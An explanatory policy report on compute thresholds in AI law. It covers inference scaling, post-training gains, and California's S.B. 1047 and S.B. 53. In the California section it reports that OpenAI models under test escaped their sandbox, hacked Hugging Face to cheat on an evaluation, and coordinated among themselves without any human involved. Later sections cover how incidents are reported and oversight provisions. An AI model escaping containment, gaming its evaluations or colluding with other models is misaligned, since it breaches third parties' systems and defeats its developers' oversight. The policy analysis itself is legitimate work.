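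Raising the threshold reduces the number of models above it but lets more capable models fall below it, and lowering it does the reverse. Heim and Koessler recognised this dilemma in 2024. They favoured regular updates and noted that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve if society's defences improve too. Transformer defended thresholds as a way to catch dangerous abilities when they first appear, so it set the long-term question aside. For that purpose, the threshold should rise as the largest models use more training compute.

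The right correction therefore depends on what a law is meant to catch. The EU defines its top tier by comparison with the most advanced current models, so its threshold should rise as models advance, and a model from 2024 could reasonably drop out. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. If a developer can build such a model with a tenth of the computation, the danger is the same and the threshold should fall, unless defences have improved enough to compensate. If it fell, the states' revenue test would spare many small companies the heaviest duties. While the threshold stays at 10^26, however, a company with billions in revenue owes neither state a safety framework if none of its models reaches it.

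## Inference scaling, post-training and better algorithms

A company can now make a model more capable with little or no increase in training compute by letting it reason longer over each question, improving it after pretraining, or getting more out of each operation during pretraining. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the computation in a training run, according to Epoch AI, so counting training operations came close to measuring the main source of a model's ability. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were still writing laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs led to better models, while companies were already turning to other methods.

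### Longer reasoning

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes roughly the same amount of computation. To use more computation on a hard question, a developer has to have the model write more. The model can work through intermediate steps, correcting mistakes and starting again, and produce thousands of tokens before it gives an answer. Or it can answer the same question many times, and a vote or a checking program then picks one of the answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls these sequential and parallel inference scaling. Both help most when a right answer is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and programming.

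Developers knew both methods before 2024 but gained little from them, because weaker models lost track of long arguments and sampling a weak model many times mostly produced more weak answers. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained specifically to reason at length. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose steadily with the computation used on each problem. According to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation on a set of abstract puzzles in December 2024 as the company's smallest reasoning model, and its score had not levelled off.

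Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated how much training extra inference can replace. With 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on a request, a model can usually match one trained with about 100 times as much computation. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

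Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's abilities are mostly fixed when training ends, so a regulator needs to count its training compute only once. With inference scaling, the same model can perform at very different levels depending on how much compute is used to run it.

### What an answer from the smaller model costs

The developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below every threshold now in law, might want it to match a model trained with 10^26. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the smaller model would have about 91 billion parameters and the larger one about 910 billion. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. The prices here assume that a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, which is optimistic, and rents for $2 an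 hour.

| | 10^24 model, ordinary answer | 10^24 model, 100 to 1,000 times more inference | 10^26 model, ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for an answer (1,000 tokens if ordinary) | 1.8 × 10^14 | 1.8 × 10^16 to 1.8 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^15 |
| Chip rental per answer | $0.0001 | $0.01 to $0.10 | $0.001 |
| Chip rental for training | $560,000 | $560,000 | $56 million |

The smaller model's answers cost 10 to 100 times as much as the larger model's, but its training costs a hundredth as much. The extra cost of its answers cancels the saving on training after between 550 million and 6 billion answers. A popular chatbot gets billions of questions a day, so a company running one would lose money on this arrangement within about a week. Pistillo and Villalobos give this as a reason the loophole may matter less than it seems.

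The reason holds for companies with many customers, but not for somebody who wants a thousand very good answers about a pathogen, which would cost between $10 and $100 in total. These prices leave out the extra cost of very long chains of reasoning, where computing each new token involves all the earlier ones, but even ten times the price would not deter them.

Inference scaling lets a model that no regulator has examined reach a level of capability that used to require 10^26 operations of training. It doesn't necessarily change which company has the best model, because the developer of the model trained with 10^26 operations can use more inference too, and would then be ahead again.

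### Gains from post-training

Researchers measure a post-training improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same benefit. If a technique has a gain of 10, a model trained with 10^25 operations and improved by that technique performs like a model without it trained with 10^26.

Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their figures, which predate reasoning models, cover techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and choosing the best of several answers. Most of these techniques improved performance on the relevant benchmark more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, that usually cost less than 1% as much as the original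 training.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) puts the gain for reasoning models at about 10 on three benchmarks of science and mathematics. In the underlying scores, which come from Epoch AI, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, got 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on a set of hard competition mathematics. With reasoning training and a large inference budget, o1 got 77% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, though OpenAI hasn't published either detail. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

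DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case because more is known about its training. Its score on a well-known American school mathematics contest rose from about 10% to 71% after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth of the computation used for pretraining. At about the same time, Pistillo and Villalobos cited evidence that fine-tuning equal to 14.4% of the original training improved performance by about 2%, and proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning only once it passed 15%. The 2% figure is a general average, while R1-Zero's gain was on a single contest that suits reinforcement learning, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, by Epoch AI's estimate, a 15% threshold would have excluded o1's training.

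None of these comparisons fully separates post-training from inference scaling, because a model trained to reason also writes much longer answers. Adding the two gains together would count part of the improvement twice.

EU law and the laws of New York and Illinois already count post-training compute, but they give every operation the same weight, whether a developer uses it for pretraining or for teaching a model to reason. This understated the effect of reasoning training on o1 and probably overstated it on Grok 4. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, roughly 10^26 operations, with little visible improvement. The first stretch of reasoning training seems to have been very productive, but the next ones may not be.

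The total leaves out some contributions to a model's abilities. Developers train separate reward models to score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and according to Epoch AI the rules exclude that computation. The rules also count nothing for tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a model access to files and other software, and the resulting system can do far more than the model alone, even though the weights and training are the same.

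Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of the four general measures of AI capability it examined also began rising faster when reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on unusual machine-learning tasks, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. If so, post-training may produce large gains mainly in the areas developers have targeted, and a compute-equivalent gain measured on mathematics is weak evidence about, for example, a model's knowledge of virology.

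### Better algorithms and better data

Pretraining has also become more efficient. Developers have found network designs that learn faster, and better ways to adjust the weights and choose which text to train on. They can also build a larger model around a smaller one they have already trained, which saves 20% to 76% of the computation, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress vary. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a range in which the computation needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six every year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a rate of about threefold a year from the price of running models on benchmarks, so their figure is an indirect guide to progress in training.

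In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the publicly known training recipe and the best public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to multiplying computation by 12.0, and better recipes to multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. This is at the low end of estimates, possibly because their largest runs used only 10^19 operations and because companies keep their best methods secret.

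The choice of rate makes a big difference to a threshold of 10^26 set in October 2023:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the needed computation to fall tenfold | Computation needed in December 2026 to match a 10^26 model of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 3.6 years | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 × 10^23 |

At the two higher rates, such a model would now fall below the EU's threshold as well as the American ones.

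If steady improvement in pretraining were the only change, legislators could deal with it by lowering the threshold on a schedule. Epoch AI makes this point in a footnote but thinks a schedule isn't enough, because developers keep adding new training stages whose effects nobody has measured well. The estimates above also differ so much that a schedule based on one of them could be wrong by a factor of 30 within about three years.

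### OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model, before post-training, predicted a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

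A steady increase in computation would not produce such a pattern. The usual scaling law has this form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while E is the error that remains however large the model gets. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data. Each further increase in N and D shrinks the two fractions by less, so under constant growth the curve should flatten, but OpenAI's curve got steeper.

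The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power all at once. If so, the steep stretch reflects OpenAI catching up and need not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's worry that the bend may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's sample was small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The exact figure of seven is uncertain because there are so few models after February, though the jump from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is large.

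For compute thresholds, the cause of the improvement matters more than its speed. A regulator counting operations would have noticed if OpenAI had used far more computation, but would have missed an improvement that came mostly from better methods. The loss figures alone don't show which happened, because they don't include how much computation went into each model.

The earlier, flat part of the curve is more informative. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Pretraining loss misses these gains by construction because, as Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model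 capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

Some critics of thresholds also described a trend that didn't last. In early 2025 Ord suggested that the era of scaling up pretraining might be ending, and Caputo saw growing evidence that it was reaching its limits. This fairly described OpenAI at the time, but in 2026 pretraining improved faster than it had before. A law that stopped using training compute in 2025 on the grounds that pretraining no longer mattered would have gone out of date within about a year.

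### Training in several places

Ordinary training needs thousands of chips close together, because they exchange corrections to the weights after every step. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, so the connections between sites can be much slower.

Spreading out a large training run weakens the assumption that outsiders can find it by looking for one huge data centre or one very large cloud contract. It does not make each operation more productive, and a developer who adds up the computation honestly gets the same total. Inference is even easier to spread out than training. Ord expects data centre inspections, identity checks on cloud customers and chip export controls to become less effective if more of a model's ability comes from running it.

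### Inference in deployment and inside training

Ord's main contribution is distinguishing two uses of extra inference with nearly opposite effects on policy. A company can use it in deployment, to answer customers' questions, or in training, to produce material for the next model to learn from.

Extra inference during deployment makes powerful AI expensive to run. If a company has enough chips to run a million copies of a new model, but each copy needs 100 times as much computation to perform at its best, the company can run only ten thousand copies at that level. The first systems that match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study them. Stolen weights would also be worth less, since the thief would still have to pay to run the model. In October 2025 Ord added an exception for thieves who need only a few answers, such as information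 about chemical or biological weapons. For them, inference scaling increases the number of models worth stealing.

Inside training, the developer pays once and every later user benefits. The simplest version is to have a reasoning model write proofs and programs, keep the ones that pass a check, and train a new model on them. A more ambitious version repeats this in a loop:

1. Give the current model a lot of inference, so that it performs above its normal level.
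2. Train a new model to produce the same results directly, without the extra inference.
3. Start again with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. Its network suggested moves, a search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search had found, in rounds of 25,000 games. Within 72 hours, the system could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network played at a professional level.

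Most work lacks Go's clear rules and undisputed winner. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company use the loop successfully on language models and took that as a reason for caution. Ruiloba Portilla cannot observe it either, but he finds that companies increasingly train small models on very large amounts of text, which makes them cheap to run. He also estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given score falls 73-fold a year. This estimate depends heavily on the averaging method, and two other methods give 27-fold and 32,000-fold. All three estimates suggest much cheaper synthetic training data.

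When companies use extra inference in deployment, a model below the compute threshold can perform like one above it. When they use it in training, the problem is mainly when oversight begins. The EU counts computation used to generate training data, so a model trained this way may well cross 10^25 FLOP. But Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only once a company puts the model on the EU market, and until then the company could use it internally to build a better one. He therefore wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and what they plan next, whether or not they have released anything. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites research concluding that the Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean in practice.

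### Hooker's critique and a reply from a MIRI fellow

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made a broader case against thresholds in July 2024, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't reliably mean more danger. "Many improvements dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds," she wrote, in a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote. One of her examples of these improvements was computation at the time of use. She wrote this two months before o1, so her argument was a prediction.

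The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, relies heavily on compute thresholds. Its technical governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Ruiloba Portilla wrote his study of inference scaling during a fellowship with that team in 2026, but it is his own work, not MIRI's official position. He wrote it in response to Ord, but it also tests the part of Hooker's argument that concerns inference.

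He collected public benchmark results and compared models by training compute and the number of tokens they used. Using more tokens raised scores by less and less, and past some point didn't raise them at all. Models with more training scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on the graduate science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He estimates that one order of magnitude more training compute is worth 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, though these two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

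He also compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times the computation of the other. The larger model scored higher throughout. It gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In general, the larger model tended to gain more per token on harder benchmarks and the smaller model on easier ones. He takes this as a sign that a model's size affects how much it can benefit from extra inference.

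He acknowledges most of the gaps in the evidence. The training compute figures for most closed models are estimates. He had too few results to sort models by training compute, tokens and release date at once, so some of the apparent advantage of heavily trained models may come from their being newer. He measured tokens instead of operations, and a smaller model uses fewer operations for each token. If both groups of models followed the usual proportions, 14 times the tokens would take less than five times the computation, so the substitution requires less extra computation than his figure suggests. He also did not study repeated sampling with a filter, the method behind some of the largest gains that Pistillo and Villalobos cite.

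He concedes that thresholds should allow for the jump that inference can produce, that the current exchange rate is only a snapshot, and that Ord's worry about inference inside training "remains a challenge". He also acknowledges that newer models can use more tokens before they stop improving. Ord has also softened his position. In February 2025 he thought inference scaling threatened to break the whole training-compute threshold approach. By October he thought it complicated the approach, and that the most capable models would probably still be the ones with the most training.

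Ord and Ruiloba Portilla now largely agree on that point, and it supports using thresholds to find the most advanced models. It gives much less support to a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, such as MIRI's limit of 10^24. If inference is worth even one order of magnitude of training compute, a model trained just within that limit can perform like one trained with ten times as much. MIRI could respond by lowering the limit, but that would prohibit many more training runs.

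### Why regulators cannot simply add inference to the count

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a fix in which a regulator would work out how much compute a model normally uses for inference, convert anything above that into equivalent training compute, and add it to the model's training total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations runs with 1,000 times the normal inference compute, which they treat as equivalent to 100 times the training compute. The model then counts as trained with 10^26 operations, which is above the EU's threshold.

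How far inference compute can substitute for training compute depends on the task. The same thousandfold increase in inference might help enormously with a proof but hardly at all with a question of fact. The substitution continues much further in mathematics and coding, so the paper acknowledges that a regulator would have to watch models trained with 10^23 or even 10^22 operations, of which there are already hundreds.

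Training compute is also a property of the model, while inference compute varies with each use. Two customers can run the same weights, one with a thousand tokens per answer and the other with a million. Ord describes the present rules as regulating dangerous objects, and says that counting inference would mean regulating dangerous uses. Whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how much compute customers used, so its developer could not know before release, and might never know if it had published the weights.

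Inference is also harder to monitor than training. A cloud company can easily identify a customer who rents ten thousand chips for three months. But inference arrives as a vast number of small requests, many of them sent by other programs, and a determined user can spread them over several accounts. Checking them means looking at what people ask, which raises privacy problems that counting training operations does not. Ansari assessed twenty possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Working commercial technology already exists for fifteen, but none was adequate against a technically capable state running the model itself.

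Ord considers a simpler version with two thresholds, 10^26 for all models and perhaps 10^24 for models trained to reason. Regulators would not need to count queries. But most new general-purpose models now reason to some degree, so the lower threshold would soon apply to nearly all of them, and it would cover many more companies than the higher one.

His other suggestion is to leave the compute count unchanged and test what a model can do with a generous inference budget. The EU already does part of this. Under its code of practice, developers are supposed to take inference into account when they assess their models, but the code applies only to models already in the top tier. To include a model trained with 10^24 operations, the Commission would have to use its power to designate models individually. Ord notes that California's S.B. 53 provides no such power.

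## California's compute line and the incident it missed

California's S.B. 53 has applied a threshold of 10^26 training operations since January 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote S.B. 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which had the same compute threshold.

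### S.B. 1047

Both houses of the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million.

In 2024 the two main tests picked out roughly the same models. A chip that sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour performs 10^26 operations for about $111 million. But the bill raised the $100 million threshold only with inflation, while the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. By mid-2026, $100 million would have bought about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would have become the harder one to meet.

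From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute line by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. It could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold. If the agency had lowered the compute line to 10^25 operations, the bill would still have exempted a training run of that size, because it would have cost about a tenth as much as a run of 10^26 and fallen below $100 million.

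Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Fines for violations that caused harm or threatened public safety could have reached 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

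Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening on the bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, in part because its trigger could miss dangerous smaller, specialised models. But the law he signed a year later kept the 10^26 compute line and dropped most of the bill's duties.

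### S.B. 53

Newsom convened a group of AI researchers in 2024, and they published their recommendations in June 2025. S.B. 53 built on those recommendations, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. According to the National Law Review, its main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later. The definition has no cost threshold. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about each new model when releasing it, such as its intended uses, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

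A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

| | S.B. 1047 as passed | S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, later training included |
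| Money test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No bar on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

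An earlier version of S.B. 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a September 2025 California Assembly analysis, legislators removed this requirement and raised the bill's revenue threshold, among other changes, to address opponents' concerns.

Legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." The law encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

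According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the idea behind S.B. 53 is that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies check what the companies say. Legislators then use the evidence to write better laws. An incident that nobody has to report is a more serious failure for S.B. 53 than for a law that mainly restricts releases, because collecting such information is much of what S.B. 53 is for.

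### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share open AI models. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The models exploited a security vulnerability and were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

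OpenAI staff added at a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards without any human involvement. Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been breaking out for months before the hack.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat, according to *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

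OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident itself. California said the incident did not meet S.B. 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. That could mean the models were trained with too little compute for the law to cover them, or that what they did was not serious enough to count as a critical safety incident.

### The compute line or the definition

S.B. 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in fits at most one of them.

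| What the law counts | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No. The target was another company's systems, and nobody was reported hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
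| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reported hurt |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. That exception probably doesn't apply here, since the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation, not follow its instructions. But a regulator would have to find that the models had deceived OpenAI, not merely exploited a flaw in its sandbox, and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could contest both findings.

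All four kinds of incident apply only to frontier models. If OpenAI trained the two models with less than 10^26 operations, it had nothing to report, however they behaved. But if nobody was hurt and the damage was limited, the first three kinds did not apply at any amount of compute, so the compute line could have affected only whether the fourth did.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, nevertheless said on 4 December that relying on the 10^26 compute line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that Anthropic does not know how other companies train their models, so it is unclear how he could be sure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, puts leading models at about 10^27 operations. If that is true of the two OpenAI models, they were above the line,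 and it was not the reason the rules missed the incident.

The model's stage of development might have mattered too. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, a model halfway through a larger run is not yet a frontier model, even if its developer plans to go well past the line.

The definition of an incident probably excluded the break-in on its own. The compute line may have excluded it too, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing how much computation went into the two models.

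### Whether S.B. 1047 would have required a report

S.B. 1047 defined a safety incident much more broadly. Its definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls. A sandbox escape fits both descriptions. Nobody had to be hurt, and the duty covered unreleased models.

To be reportable, the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in revealed an existing danger without adding to it. The state could have answered that models able to hack a company are more dangerous on the open internet than in a sandbox. The state's argument seems stronger, and a developer facing a 72-hour deadline would have had good reason to report the incident before disputing whether it was required to.

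Wiener's case is weaker on which models the bill would have covered, because S.B. 1047's threshold for coverage was harder to meet than S.B. 53's. The state agency's power to change the compute line would not have taken effect until January 2027, so in July 2026 the bill would still have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill also did not say explicitly that later training counts toward the total. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, S.B. 53 would cover the resulting model, but the developer could have disputed coverage under S.B. 1047.

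Wiener is probably right if the incident fell outside S.B. 53 because of the bill's narrow definition. But if the reason was the compute threshold, S.B. 1047 would not have covered the incident either.

A duty to report would not by itself have stopped the break-in. S.B. 1047's ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was doing evaluation. But OpenAI would still have had to be able to shut a model down, and an auditor would have examined its controls once a year. An auditor might have noticed a weak sandbox, particularly if the agents had been escaping it for months.

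### OpenAI's request and the state's review

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen S.B. 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

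This wording would cover the July break-in without anyone having to prove injury, deception or a higher risk of catastrophe. But it fits that incident so closely that it could miss others, such as a model disabling its developer's own monitoring or copying its weights to a hidden server without touching a third party's information. The request also concerns frontier models, so a model below the compute line would remain outside the law unless legislators changed that line too.

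One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the same safeguards. OpenAI has said that tighter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The expert may well be right about OpenAI's interests, but that is a reason to limit the costly duties to large companies. Reporting a break-in costs far less than securing a training run.

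Newsom ordered a review on 18 September, two years after he vetoed tougher rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's article of the same title (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The order cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols.

The state's Government Operations Agency published the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations:

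- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, instead of letting each company write its own.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies should have verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.

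The review also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The governor's list of recommendations contains no replacement for the 10^26 line. Standards that applied to every AI company would not need one, but mandatory independent testing of every small developer's models would be very expensive, so the state will probably have to decide again which companies to cover. Separately, the Department of Technology is due to report by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the law's definitions.

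S.B. 1047 included both the shutdown and the independent checks. Legislators still have to pass them, and Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

### Claude models below the line

McCandlish's statement of 4 December also contained a rare disclosure about training. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, some with much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected it to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. He acknowledged that the disclosure would put Anthropic at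 some competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important to withhold the information.

Earlier evidence that strong models were falling below the thresholds came mainly from estimates of how fast algorithms improve. Here one of the largest AI companies confirms that its own general-purpose models have fallen below them. Newsom's objection to S.B. 1047 was right in this respect, although he had expected the problem to come from smaller, specialised models.

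Under S.B. 53, Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report for a model below the line or tell the state about a critical safety incident involving it. If at least one of its models is above the line, as "most" suggests, the company still needs a safety framework, but the law does not require that framework to cover models below the line. Anthropic therefore largely chooses which rules to follow for most of its 2026 releases.

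At least as 凤凰网 reports it, the statement does not name any models, so the exceptions could include the most capable ones. It covers only models that Anthropic released, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. It also does not specify what the compute total includes. Pretraining compute alone could be below 10^26 even if the legal total, which includes reinforcement learning, was above it.

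### The dispute over 10^25

According to McCandlish, Anthropic supported S.B. 53 with 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the line to 10^25 for models from large developers. He expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and would therefore have more models covered.

The lower line also appears in a draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote and Politico obtained in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

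The bill drew objections from opposite sides. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*). S.B. 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

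Sacks wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations behind leading models. He argued that rules at that level would burden smaller developers and favour richer companies that can absorb the cost (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

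McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the comparison with leading models. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed line. Sacks may still be right about other companies. If one leading developer uses 10^27 operations and another uses less than 10^26 for models of similar ability, a line set just below 10^27 will not cover the second developer's models.

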